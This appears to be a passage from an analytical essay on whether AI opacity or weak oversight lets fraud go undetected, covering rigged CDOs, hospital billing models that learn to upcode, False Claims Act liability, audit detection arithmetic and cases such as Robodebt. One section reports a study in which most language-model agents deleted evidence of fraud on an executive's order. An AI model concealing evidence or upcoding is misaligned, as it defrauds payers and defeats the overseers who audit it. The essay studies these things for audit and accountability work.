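In the basic model, buyers can prove the fraud once they have lost money, because by then every loan in the lemon classes has defaulted and those classes are easy to recognise. Arora and colleagues also consider a version in which lemon classes look like unlucky good ones, with default rates of 20% to 80% in good classes and 50% to 80% in lemon classes. In this version, finding the rigged products seems to remain hard even after the losses, although buyers might still be able to tell that the grouping wasn't random. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, goes too far in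 suggesting that a defrauded buyer can never prove tampering.

### What the result depends on

Nobody has proved the conjecture that the hidden dense subgraph problem is hard. The CITP post calls the problem NP-complete, which means that an efficient method for solving every instance would also solve a huge family of other problems that most computer scientists think are intractable. But NP-completeness only concerns the worst cases, and the seller needs the stronger assumption that the problem is hard in typical cases, where the rest of the drawing is random.

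There is some evidence that the problem is hard. Jones, Potechin and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest $k$-Subgraph*, proved that a powerful general family of algorithms fails on a closely related version of the problem, in exactly the range where theorists had predicted difficulty. They called this the strongest evidence so far, but acknowledged that the evidence for hardness "stands to be improved". The result rules out only that family of algorithms. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (September 2026) still treated the hardness of a related problem, in which every dot in the hidden group is joined to every other, as a conjecture.

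The modelled market is also simplified. Real sellers try to diversify their products instead of grouping loans at random, and the theorems describe what happens as a market grows very large, so they don't show whether any particular bank's products are too numerous to check. Keith Irwin, commenting on the CITP post, objected that nobody had calculated how long the check would take for real CDOs, and that problems of this type are often manageable at the sizes found in practice. Boaz Barak, one of the four researchers, conceded that they had not studied actual products. He expected real-world complications to make checking harder, and added that analysts ran simple simulations that would miss a planted group anyway. Relying on those simulations was weak oversight if a better algorithm would have found the rigging.

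The best-known allegation from the financial crisis is also a better example of weak disclosure than of computational difficulty. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had chosen particularly bad mortgages for a product called Abacus, working with an investor who was betting against it. Two banks that bought parts of Abacus lost almost $1 billion. According to Arora and colleagues, the buyers did not know how Goldman had chosen the mortgages, so a sentence of disclosure would have told them what they needed to know.

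The CDO example has limited bearing on the dispute about opacity, mainly because CDOs are not opaque in the way a neural network is. Everyone understands how each product works, and the seller fully understands the booby trap. Buyers lack a list of the lemon classes, and if an employee leaked it, anyone could expose the scheme by counting. With a neural network there may be no such list to leak, since the engineer who trained it may know no more than the auditor about why it chose a code. The obstacle is then a mismatch with human reasoning rather than the amount of computation, as it is in the CDO market. Difficult computation also doesn't imply deceit. Braverman and Pasricha's *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* showed that some financial products can be intractable to price even when nobody has hidden information and every seller is honest.

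If the conjecture holds, the CDO result shows that careful checking with full access to the products can fail even when nobody has been negligent. Undetected fraud therefore doesn't always come from a gap in oversight. The fraud triangle doesn't need a fourth condition to cover this case, because a seller who realises that no buyer can check the grouping has perceived an opportunity, which is already one of the three.

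### Products that are easier to check

Arora and colleagues also found that some designs resist tampering. The ordinary CDO is vulnerable because its payout depends on a simple count of defaults, which a fairly small number of bad loans can push over the threshold. Their 2009 draft proposes two other formulas, one of which pays out only if the number of repaid loans is odd. As long as the product contains at least one loan with a 50% chance of repayment, the chance of a payout stays at 50%, so the seller has to fill almost the whole product with lemons to change that. But few investors would want a product that one extra repayment could make worthless, and a seller who could influence the last loan would control the result.

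The other formula works like a knockout tournament. It groups the loans in threes, takes the majority result in each group, then groups those results in threes and repeats until one is left. With 729 loans, which takes six rounds, a seller would need to control roughly 64 of them to affect the outcome, compared with about 27 for a simple count. To rig many products, the seller would therefore have to plant a much denser group, which buyers could find once they knew which loans had defaulted. Arora, Barak and colleagues called these designs "very preliminary" in slides for a talk on their paper, *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*.

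*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2019) offers a more practical solution, which keeps the payout formula and changes how loans are grouped into products. Checking an arbitrary drawing for a dense group may be intractable, but mathematicians know how to construct particular drawings that provably contain none. The seller has to use one of these, and buyers can easily confirm that the products match it. The seller still decides which loans go where but gains little from this if each loan appears in relatively few products. Zuckerman's proof covers ordinary tranches and allows for loans defaulting together in a downturn. He suggests that sellers might use such a drawing to attract buyers, or that a regulator might require it.

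Opacity is partly a design choice. Buyers who can't check the grouping a seller offers may be able to insist on one that is easy to check. Similarly, an insurer could ask a hospital to assign its most expensive codes by written rules, even if a neural network handles the rest. This would reduce the inherent risk, whereas adding reviewers would only address the control risk.

### What this means for a billing model

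Cryptographers have proved, under standard hardness assumptions, that some tampering with machine-learning models can escape any efficient inspection. Even skilled auditors with full access to a model therefore can't promise to find every manipulation.

The proof shows that a capable adversary could tamper with a model undetectably, but it doesn't show that this is likely in an ordinary business model. A hospital manager who wants more revenue would find it much easier to reward the model for what insurers pay, and that choice is visible in the training objective. The insurer is also better placed to detect manipulation than the CDO buyer, because it can check bills against patients' records, while the buyer has to decide before any loan has defaulted.

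For most models used in business, a clean inspection is good evidence, but not proof, that nobody has rigged the model. This evidence is weakest when the people who built the model had both the skill and a reason to rig it, as an outside vendor might if it were paid a share of the hospital's revenue. In that case, the insurer or auditor would do better to control how the vendor builds the model, or to have someone else train it, than to spend longer studying the finished parameters. Neither measure helps if a billing model learned to upcode without anyone intending it, because both guard against deliberate tampering.

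## When a model overbills and nobody told it to

A billing model can overbill without anyone rigging it. Zweers and colleagues call the upcoding that their example system learns "algorithmic fraud without any direct human manipulation", but they don't explain how the system would learn it or who would have committed the fraud. How it learns matters for deciding who is responsible, because people choose only some parts of the process.

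### How a payment target leads to upcoding

US hospitals receive most of their payment for inpatient care as a fixed sum per stay, based on the patient's diagnoses. A secondary diagnosis, such as a complication, can move the stay into a higher-paying tier because sicker patients are expected to need more care. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the payment can therefore rise even when the care hasn't changed.

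Suppose, with invented figures, that insurers pay a hospital $12,000 for code A (severe pneumonia) and $7,000 for code B (ordinary pneumonia). A patient with pneumonia needed extra oxygen overnight but no ventilator, so the chart is ambiguous. Of 1,000 patients with similar charts, 200 had severe pneumonia and the rest had ordinary pneumonia. If the hospital bills code A for all of them, insurers accept it for 700 and lower the other 300 to code B. They never question code B.

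| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the code is correct | 20% | 80% |
| Average payment | $10,500 | $7,000 |

A model trained for accuracy will choose code B for this chart, and one trained to maximize payment will choose code A, even if the two have the same formula and differ only in their training objective.

Training gets there gradually. If q is the share of these charts to which the model assigns code A, then:

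average payment = $7,000 + $3,500 × q

share of correct codes = 80% − 60% × q

Every increase in q brings in more money, so training on payment raises q until nearly all the charts get code A, whereas training on accuracy lowers it towards zero. Whether the patient had severe pneumonia affects the payment only through what insurers accept.

Stricter insurers wouldn't necessarily solve this. Even if they caught every false code A and lowered it to code B, billing code A for everyone would still bring in $8,000 per chart on average, because the 200 genuine cases would earn $12,000 each and the hospital would lose nothing on the rest. Upcoding becomes unprofitable only when the hospital pays a penalty for rejected claims, and at the original acceptance rate that penalty would have to exceed about $11,700 per rejected claim.

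The training data can make the problem worse. A payment record shows what the insurer paid, not whether the code was right, so a false code that nobody questioned counts as a success. Training for accuracy doesn't fully avoid this if accuracy is measured by agreement with the hospital's past coders, who may also have upcoded. Wennberg and colleagues cite US government auditors who found a sustained trend towards higher-severity Medicare bills from 2014 to 2019, when human coders still did most of this work.

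A model can learn to overbill from associations that don't look like a plan to overcharge. It may learn that insurers tend to pay code A when a nurse's note mentions oxygen, or that one insurer rarely objects. In the weighted sum described earlier, training would raise the weights on those two inputs in the score for code A. Both associations are real, and no one makes a false statement until the hospital puts code A on the bill of a patient who had ordinary pneumonia.

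Once the hospital starts using the model, its managers see revenue rise. If 1,000 such charts come in each month, correct coding would bring in $8 million, but the model brings in $10.5 million. The extra $2.5 million comes from the 500 false codes that insurers accept. A high accuracy figure may hide this. One developer told the US GAO, the government's audit office, that its coding software was more than 95% accurate at a five-hospital system. If the 1,000 doubtful charts are among 20,000 and the model codes the rest correctly, it is 96% accurate even though it makes 800 errors, all in the hospital's favour.

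If the hospital then retrains the model on these bills, the 500 accepted false codes count as further evidence that code A pays. Insurers may respond with tighter rules. In October 2025, for example, Cigna, a large US insurer, began automatically lowering many claims for high-level doctor's visits unless the documentation clearly supported them, according to *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025). Retraining on payments will then favour whatever still gets through, so the model could learn which charts pass such a rule without getting any better at recognising sick patients.

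The accuracy-trained model is also flawed, because it assigns code B to all 1,000 charts. That is right 80% of the time but costs the hospital $1 million a month in payments for the 200 patients who really were severely ill. The hospital has a legitimate reason to want that money and needs a model that can tell the 200 from the 800. Training on payment does little to produce one, because billing code A for everyone brings in more money.

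### When someone builds the bias in

In the Practice Fusion case, the design was deliberate. The San Francisco company sold software that kept patients' records and gave doctors alerts with advice on treatment. According to the Department of Justice's 2020 *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted that it had asked for and received kickbacks from a major opioid company. It had sought nearly $1 million for an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it, and Practice Fusion promoted the deal as a good return on the money.

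The criminal charges were for taking kickbacks and conspiring to do so. Practice Fusion agreed to more than $26 million in fines and forfeiture under a deferred prosecution agreement. It also paid about $118.6 million in civil settlements, which covered thirteen other arrangements with drug companies as well. The department alleged that Practice Fusion had let drug companies choose the medical guidelines behind alerts, set the criteria for when an alert appeared and sometimes write its text. No court ruled on these further allegations.

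Technical opacity played little part in this case. A doctor reading the alert could not tell that a marketing department had helped to write it, but anyone with the company's files could have found out. In Burrell's terms, this was secrecy, and the payments and sales pitches showed what the companies wanted. The settlement's remedy suits that problem because a reviewer can read an alert's criteria and ask who paid for them. It requires an independent body to review and approve every sponsored alert before the company can use it.

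A billing model trained with payment as its target may leave much less evidence of anyone's purpose. One hospital might choose that target because its managers want inflated bills, and another because payment data was the easiest to obtain. The two could end up with identical models and identical bills, so a reviewer who studied only the parameters could not tell which hospital meant to overbill.

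### What has happened to bills since hospitals adopted AI

Hospitals now use two kinds of AI tool that can affect what they charge. AI scribes draft the medical note from the conversation between doctor and patient. Coding tools use the notes and test results to propose diagnoses to bill. According to Axios, insurers and providers in a working group run by the Peterson institute agree that coding intensity (roughly, how severe and complex the billed care appears) has risen, particularly in 2025, but they disagree about what the rise means.

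The most careful estimate of how AI scribes affect billing is small. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco. They compared the change in billing among the 698 doctors who adopted a scribe with the change among those who didn't, using relative value units, the standard US measure of how much a medical service involves. Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit and 1.81 more per week. Holmgren and colleagues value the weekly gain at $3,044 per doctor per year. Some of it came from adopters having 0.80 more visits a week.

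Insurers didn't deny more of the adopters' claims, which might mean the new codes were right or that insurers weren't checking them closely. Holmgren and colleagues say further research must establish whether the gain came from more services or accurate coding, and not from upcoding. The doctors chose whether to use the tool, so adopters may have differed from the other doctors in ways the comparison missed.

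Reports from individual health systems and vendors show larger effects. Dai and colleagues cite an 11% rise in doctors' billed work at Riverside Health in Virginia, and a 14% rise in the diagnoses per visit that count towards a patient's risk score. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* covered health systems that had publicly announced they were using scribes. According to HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, visits shifted towards higher-intensity codes across those systems, though by differing amounts. Organisations that advertise a new tool may well be those that benefited most from it, so these figures probably overstate the typical effect.

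The main evidence on hospital stays comes from insurers. Wennberg and colleagues analysed claims to Blue Cross Blue Shield plans from April 2022 to March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of stays billed as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% in the others. In hospitals where diagnoses of anaemia from blood loss after childbirth grew by at least 30%, they went from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity stays, but transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%.

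The evidence linking the rise to AI is much weaker than the evidence of the rise itself. Wennberg and colleagues infer the link from timing, the concentration of growth in certain hospitals and diagnoses, and announcements by vendors and health systems. DHInsights notes that the research suggests a connection but is not definitive. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* nevertheless estimates that about $2.3 billion of national spending "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that in September 2026 the association put its own cost at about $942 million over two years.

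Hospitals explain the shift differently, though both they and insurers have a financial interest in their accounts of each other. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes part of the shift to changes in the diagnostic coding systems, which lead providers to report more specific and more serious diagnoses. It also accuses insurers of upcoding, citing a 2025 report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The report found that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run and the government funds.

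### Telling fuller documentation from false claims

A higher bill can be more accurate. Busy doctors leave out long-standing conditions and understate how complicated a decision was. Dai and colleagues say that a rise in billing after a hospital adopts a scribe often reflects details that doctors used to omit. According to LaPointe, the makers of billing tools tell insurers the same thing. A claim is false only if the patient's condition or care doesn't support the code.

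In the pneumonia example, a hospital that switches from the accuracy-trained model to the payment-trained one goes from no code A bills to 1,000. Of these, 200 are corrections and 800 are false. An insurer that sees only the billing totals can't separate the corrections from the false bills. Hannah Neprash, a health policy researcher whom HFMA quotes, says the challenge is knowing whether increases reflect "truly more complex care" or just higher spending.

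The anaemia figures allow a rough attempt at dividing the increase. The fast-growing hospitals started at 4.0%, well below the 7.9% at the other hospitals, so they may have been missing genuine cases. Catching up would explain a rise to about 8%, but not the further rise to 12.3% while the others reached only 8.2%, unless the fast-growing hospitals had unusually ill patients or the others were also missing cases.

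The comparison with transfusions isn't decisive, because doctors can treat milder anaemia with iron. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer’s Perspective* notes that the insurers' analysis assumes a need for transfusion. Wennberg and colleagues report better evidence from one Blue Cross plan, which audited maternity charts at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays. Fewer than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria. This suggests that many of the codes there were wrong, but it doesn't show that an AI tool chose them or that anyone knew they were wrong. It was also an insurer's audit of one extreme case, so it doesn't show what is typical.

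Scribes make the distinction harder to draw because they help write the record an auditor would check the code against. If a scribe adds a symptom the patient never mentioned, the inflated code will match the inflated note. Dai and colleagues recommend that doctors actively review every diagnosis instead of letting the software accept it automatically, and that health systems compare a random sample of signed notes with the audio.

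### What the hospital has to know

The auditors' definition of fraud requires an intentional act, so learned overbilling is an error until someone knows about it. Suppose a manager at the hospital discovers in June that most of the code A bills are false and lets them continue. The false bills in July are then fraud, even though the model hasn't changed since it made the errors in May.

The US False Claims Act makes a person liable for knowingly submitting a false claim for government money or causing someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge that the claim is false, as well as deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it is true. The government doesn't have to prove a specific intent to defraud, but an innocent mistake or ordinary carelessness is not enough for liability. Violators generally owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim.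 The Act covers bills to Medicare and other public programmes, while a private insurer has to rely on its contract with the hospital and on other fraud laws.

A hospital manager who reads an audit of the false codes and keeps billing has actual knowledge. A manager who suspects the codes are wrong and cancels the audit to avoid finding out is deliberately ignorant. A manager might show reckless disregard by putting the model into service without checking any charts after engineers warn that a payment target could produce false codes.

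The difficult case is a hospital where nobody thought of the danger. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the Act looks to what defendants themselves knew and believed, rather than what a reasonable person might have believed. Defendants are reckless if they submit claims while conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claims are false. The Court left open whether defendants are also reckless if they miss a risk so obvious that they should have known about it. That question would apply to a hospital that trained a model on payment without thinking about the consequences.

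In large organisations, knowledge is also split among employees. An engineer may know that the model's target is payment, a finance officer may know that code A bills have risen sharply, and a nurse may know that few patients were that ill. In a 2010 case against the contractor SAIC, a federal appeals court refused to let the government prove knowledge by combining what different employees knew. This problem exists without machine learning, but a trained model probably makes it more common, because no single employee has to decide to inflate a bill.

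A hospital that overbills innocently finds it harder to plead ignorance as time passes. Once it identifies a Medicare overpayment, it must return the money within 60 days, with some extra time to investigate, and knowingly keeping the money can itself violate the False Claims Act. The Department of Justice's *AIDS Healthcare Foundation Agrees to Pay $1.44M* (2026) describes allegations of both submitting false or invalid diagnosis codes and failing to delete them.

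Other recent settlements also concern false codes in Medicare Advantage, where the government pays more for patients with more serious diagnoses. In the largest, The Villages Health, a Florida provider, agreed in August 2026 to pay about $542 million. The Justice Department said the provider had fabricated codes from 2020 to 2024, according to Parduhn (2026), in *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*. Law360's *Bankrupt Villages Health System Agrees To $541.5M FCA Deal* reports that the provider had disclosed the conduct itself. The Department of Justice's *Medicare Advantage Provider Monogram Health Agrees to Pay $2.4M* (2026) concerns a company accused of causing the submission of false codes. The vendor of a billing model could also be liable on that basis.

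The summaries of these settlements don't mention AI. They show that the government pursues false diagnosis codes, but not how a court would treat a hospital whose model had learned to produce them.

### Whether a black box defeats the law

Yavar Bathaee, a lawyer, argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that opaque models undermine the law's basic tests of intent and causation. Courts can't observe intent, so they infer it from what people did and the consequences they could expect. The instructions in an ordinary program are good evidence of what its author wanted. But someone who gives an opaque model a broad goal may be unable to predict how it will pursue that goal, in which case the model's behavior is weak evidence of what the person intended.

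Tests of causation are similarly difficult to apply. The law often limits responsibility to harm that a person could reasonably have foreseen, and it is hard to foresee what an unpredictable model will do. Courts may also need to know how a piece of information affected a decision, which nobody can establish if the model's reasoning is inaccessible. Bathaee feared that people who deploy such models would escape liability they would otherwise face.

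He proposed a sliding scale that would keep the usual legal tests where a model is transparent or people supervise it, and relax them where a model is opaque or acts autonomously. He preferred this to strict liability or detailed transparency rules, which he thought might discourage innovation and shut out smaller firms. Opacity and lack of supervision are separate reasons for relaxing the tests under his proposal, much as they are separate conditions of fraud in the Diamond.

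His argument is weaker for the billing model than for a trading program whose effects on a market are hard to trace. An investigator can establish that a code is false by examining the patient's record, and can calculate the loss from the price list, without explaining the model's weights. The investigator must still find out whether people at the hospital knew, and the evidence for that is in their emails, meeting minutes and audit reports.

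The usual reply to Bathaee is that people supply the intent when they choose the objective or ignore warnings. The argument about ignored warnings is more convincing. If insurers reject 300 of every 1,000 code A bills and nurses complain that the diagnoses are wrong, a manager who keeps using the model can't plausibly blame its complexity, because the manager can tell that it often chooses code A wrongly without knowing why.

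Choosing the objective is weaker evidence. A manager who rewards a model for payment wants more revenue but does not necessarily want false bills, and the hospital really was underpaid for 200 patients. The choice becomes incriminating if the manager understood that the target rewarded any code insurers would pay, genuine or false. This is obvious from the table of average payments, which covers one chart and two codes, but may be much less obvious to someone buying a finished product from a vendor that never disclosed the target.

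Opacity therefore protects a hospital mainly before anyone has reason to be suspicious. Until then, the staff can honestly say they didn't know what the model had learned, and a court would have to decide whether they should have checked. After the first credible warning, the staff's response matters much more than how hard the model is to interpret.

### Opacity as an excuse

A dishonest manager can also use "the model chose the code" as an excuse. Zweers and colleagues argue that organisations can present a deceptive system as inevitable or beyond their control, which lets staff keep thinking of themselves as ethical, much as Cressey's embezzlers did by calling their theft "borrowing".

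For Cressey, the rationalization had to come before the crime and help make it possible. A manager who approves the payment target while telling colleagues that the software will find the right codes by itself may be rationalizing in this way. A manager who blames the model only once investigators arrive is offering a defence, which may be false but did not contribute to the overbilling. Emails from before the launch could distinguish the two cases. Interviews afterwards would have the same weakness as Cressey's interviews with prisoners.

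A model can serve as an excuse without being opaque if colleagues believe nobody could understand it, and they may believe this of a simple formula they have never asked to see. If an explanation tool later showed why the model preferred code A, the manager would lose the excuse, but reviewers with the authority to demand an answer might achieve the same result. How often opacity works this way is unknown, since Zweers and colleagues offer reasoning and hypothetical cases rather than measurements.

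If they are right, opacity is partly a matter of rationalization, and an investigator has a practical reason to ask why a hospital chose a model that nobody could interpret. If a readable model performed just as well and the managers rejected it because they preferred not to know, their choice is evidence of deliberate ignorance.

### Language models that hid evidence

Some AI systems help to conceal fraud because people ask them to. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 language models as agents, which can take actions as well as produce text. In a simulation, each model monitored staff messages at a fictional company, with instructions to protect the company's profits and obey its chief executive. The executive then asked the model to delete messages that contained evidence of fraud and other serious wrongdoing.

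Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each of 16 models. Twelve suppressed evidence in at least half of their runs, and the other four never did. The instructions pushed the models strongly towards obedience, and there was only one scenario, which some models may have recognised as a test. The main developers have also released newer models since the experiments in January 2026. The results therefore don't show how often a current agent would do this in a real company, but they do show that many of the models tested would put an employer's orders above the law.

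This differs from learned upcoding because the models' instructions put profit first and the request was explicit, so they did not have to discover that concealment was profitable. In 85 of the 105 runs that ended in suppression, the model wrote about the evidence of wrongdoing before deleting the messages. In the other 20 it gave little reasoning, but the deletion command was still there to read. An auditor could have discovered the cover-up without interpreting any of the model's parameters, so missing it would have been far more a failure of oversight than of opacity.

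## Telling opacity from weak oversight in a given system

The reasoning that attributes the language models' cover-ups to weak oversight also applies to other systems. If a competent, independent reviewer with full access and a realistic budget would find the wrongdoing, the problem is weak oversight, because the organisation could have found it and didn't. Otherwise, the problem is opacity.

### Applying the test

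The reviewer in this question is hypothetical, and the conditions rule out the ordinary reasons for missing a fraud. Real reviewers may lack statistical training, report to the department that profits from the bills, or have no right to see the vendor's files. An organisation can correct all of these problems, so they count as weak oversight even if the model is also hard to interpret. The budget has to be realistic because a reviewer with unlimited money could recode every chart in the hospital, which nobody will pay for. A sensible budget depends on how much money is at stake.

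Whether the problem is opacity or weak oversight also depends on what the reviewer is trying to find. In the pneumonia example, the payment-trained model bills code A for 1,000 doubtful charts a month, and 800 of those codes are false. If an independent coder charges $40 a chart (an invented price), recoding 200 of those charts at random would cost $8,000 and should turn up about 160 false codes. That is cheap compared with the $2.5 million a month brought in by the false codes that insurers accept. Overbilling on that scale is therefore an oversight problem, even if nobody can explain the model.

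Now suppose another model inflates a bill only when a particular insurer, ward and phrase in the notes occur together, which happens in one chart in 10,000. A random sample of 200 charts has about a 2% chance of including one of them. If a written rule caused the inflated bills, the reviewer could find it by reading the rules, however rarely it applied. A neural network has no such rule to read, so opacity keeps this fault hidden.

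If the answer is no, the auditor should also ask whether the reviewer would have found the problem if written rules had produced the same bills. Two good doctors may disagree about whether a patient's pneumonia was severe, and a readable rule wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the difficulty comes from the medicine rather than the model.

A hospital can try part of this test by hiring outside reviewers and giving them the files, mixed with some charts whose codes it knows to be false. Without these planted errors, a clean report could mean either that the bills are honest or that the reviewers can't recognise a false code. The planted errors show how often the reviewers recognise false codes, but only for the kinds of error the hospital thought to plant.

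### Three questions from an auditor

The senior director whom Zweers and colleagues interviewed suggested that auditors address opacity by asking who controls the model, whether its logic is documented, and whether outcomes can be verified. These questions are useful because an auditor can ask them at a hospital before anyone has examined the model.

Control over changes to a system is a matter of oversight. If the vendor can retrain the billing model overnight without the hospital's approval, the hospital needs an approval rule, whether or not the model is readable. Zweers and colleagues similarly advise auditors to check whether someone could interfere with a system without being noticed or needing permission.

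Documentation gives less clear evidence. A complete file would show that the engineers trained the model to maximize payment, which records they used and what they later changed, but not why a particular patient received code A. Missing documents are therefore a sign of weak oversight, but a complete set doesn't show that the model is easy to interpret.

How much harm opacity can do depends on how well reviewers can verify the model's output. Opacity does the least harm when they can check a medical code against a reliable patient record. They rely much more on understanding how the model works when an AI scribe wrote the record, or when the right answer won't be known for years, as with a long-term loan.

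The senior director also said that an audit can't continue without proper access and cooperation. A vendor's refusal to cooperate shows who controls access to the files, but not whether a reviewer could have understood them.

### The chance of catching a false claim

Another of the interviewed auditors remarked that "you won't be able to look at 100% of the transactions". For a reviewer to catch a false claim, it has to be among those the reviewer looks at, and the reviewer then has to recognise that it is false:

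chance of catching a false claim = review rate × recognition rate

Weak oversight mainly lowers the review rate, and opacity mainly lowers the recognition rate. If p is the chance of catching one false claim, the chance of catching at least one of 100 is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Review rate | Recognition rate | Chance of catching one false claim | Chance of catching at least one in 100 |
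|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 3% | 95% |
| 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% | 1% | 63% |

Recognition could be as low as 2% if every chart is ambiguous. A reviewer who checks the charts one at a time may find code A defensible in each, because only the pattern across hundreds of charts is wrong.

The last column makes the third row look better than it is. Reviewers there have a 63% chance of catching something, but on average they catch one false claim in 100, which the hospital can easily dismiss as a slip. Even if they reviewed every claim, they would catch only 2% of the false ones, which is less than the reviewers in the first row catch by looking at one claim in 20, because those reviewers usually recognize a false claim.

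The multiplication fits the view that opacity and weak oversight are both forms of opportunity, because a manager who is thinking of inflating codes cares about the overall chance of being caught. That chance is 0.1% in the second row. It would also be 0.1%, and the temptation would be the same, in a perfectly readable system where reviewers recognised 60% of false claims but looked at only one claim in 600.

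The remedies differ, however. The readable system needs more reviewers. In the second row, the hospital could raise the chance to 1% either by reviewing ten times as many claims or by raising the recognition rate from 2% to 20%. But reviewing more claims means paying for the extra review, and even reviewing every claim would raise the chance only to 2%. A simpler model or better evidence for reviewers could raise it further.

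### What the calculation assumes

The last column assumes that catches are independent, so that missing one false claim doesn't make a reviewer more likely to miss the next. This is doubtful for a trained model, which may make the same mistake for the same reason every time. At the other extreme, a reviewer either understands the pattern and recognises every false claim, or doesn't and recognises none. If the recognition rates in the table are the chances of understanding the pattern, the chances of at least one catch become about 60%, 2% and 2%, so ten times as much review doesn't improve them. Real reviewers probably fall between the extremes, so the table is likely to overstate what extra review can do about an opaque model.

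The calculation also assumes that false claims are as likely as any others to reach a reviewer. Many organisations send people only the cases where a model's confidence is low. A model trained on payment may assign code A to the doubtful pneumonia charts with high confidence, because code A pays, so the review rate could be 5% overall but close to zero for the false claims. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on the reviewers' competence. Its experiment covered one task and one model, and didn't test reviewers. An auditor should therefore ask how a hospital chooses the claims it reviews, and insist that some of the sample be random.

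Finally, the table keeps the number of false claims fixed, but people who commit fraud may respond to the risk of being caught. Schöndube and Schöndube-Pirchegger (2025), in *Availability of AI tools and their effect on the auditing process*, treat an audit as a game between an auditor and a manager. The manager gains F if a fraud goes undetected and pays a penalty P if the auditor finds it. The auditor chooses an amount of effort a, which costs c per unit and detects fraud with probability 1 − e^(−ba), where b is how effective the effort is. Missing a fraud costs the auditor D. In the simplest version of the game, the two sides settle at these values:

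chance that a fraud goes undetected = P / (F + P)

chance that the manager commits fraud = c(F + P) / (bDP)

Schöndube and Schöndube-Pirchegger don't discuss opaque models, but opacity would plausibly lower b, because an hour of checking achieves less. If b were halved, the auditor would put in twice the effort and catch the same share of frauds, but there would be twice as many frauds and the audits would cost more. An insurer that tracked only its detection rate would not notice the change.

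This result depends on a manager and an auditor each predicting the other's behaviour perfectly. It also applies only to deliberate fraud, since the threat of an audit can't deter upcoding that nobody knows about.

### Four cases

The table below sorts four real cases by whether the people in a position to check the system could see how it worked and whether anyone checked it effectively.

| | Little effective checking | Active checking |
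|---|---|---|
| **Checkers could see the logic** | Robodebt (Australia) | Amazon's recruitment tool |
| **Checkers couldn't see the logic** | Dutch childcare benefit model | Volkswagen's emissions software |

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half, averaging made it look as if they had earned $1,000 every fortnight, and the government demanded money back. The rule was simple enough for anyone to follow with a pocket calculator. Government lawyers had doubted the scheme's legality before it began, and a royal commission concluded in 2023 that it was neither fair nor legal. A more readable system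 would have made no difference, because the government needed someone with the authority and the will to stop the scheme.

Volkswagen's emissions fraud, by contrast, relied on opacity. Regulators tested its diesel cars in laboratories, but the engine software detected the tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and fully controlled emissions only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on ordinary roads and reported in 2014 that two Volkswagen models had emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The company admitted the scheme in 2015 and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

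By the counterfactual test, the Volkswagen emissions fraud was a problem of access, though people often cite it as an example of fraud hidden in an opaque system. Volkswagen's engineers had written the code and knew what it did. A competent reviewer with the code and its documentation could have found the part that recognised a test, and security researchers did later find it in the cars' software. In Burrell's terms this was secrecy, and a right to inspect the code would have given regulators a remedy.

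Zweers and colleagues cite Amazon's experimental recruitment tool, a trained model, as an example of bias. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had learned from past applications, mostly from men, to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon's engineers discovered this through active oversight and made the tool neutral towards such terms. But the model's opacity prevented them from ruling out other ways it might discriminate, and the company abandoned the project.

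The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare benefit claims for closer checks. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials who reviewed the high-risk claims had no information about why the model had flagged them. The most obvious problem was that the model used nationality as an input. A reviewer with access to the list of inputs would have seen this, so this too was mainly a failure of oversight.

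Of the four cases, only Volkswagen's was an established fraud, and its software did not use machine learning. Robodebt, which did not use machine learning either, produced unlawful debts, and the other two cases concerned discrimination. So none is an example of fraud through a trained model, and none shows a reviewer with full access failing to find a fraud. We can't conclude from this that such frauds are rare, because we only know about the cases that someone exposed.

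### The missing field data

No published field study appears to compare how often fraud occurs, or how long it lasts, in opaque and readable systems that are otherwise alike. The nearest evidence concerns how prepared auditors feel. The Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit and AI-Enabled Fraud* surveyed 373 senior audit leaders in North America in late 2025 and found that 62% considered their teams unprepared or minimally prepared to detect fraud that uses AI. They most often blamed a lack of suitable tools (57%) and of skilled staff (55%), both of which an organisation can fix. But the survey covered schemes in which criminals use AI against a company, such as phishing and forged invoices, and not whether anyone could interpret the company's own models.

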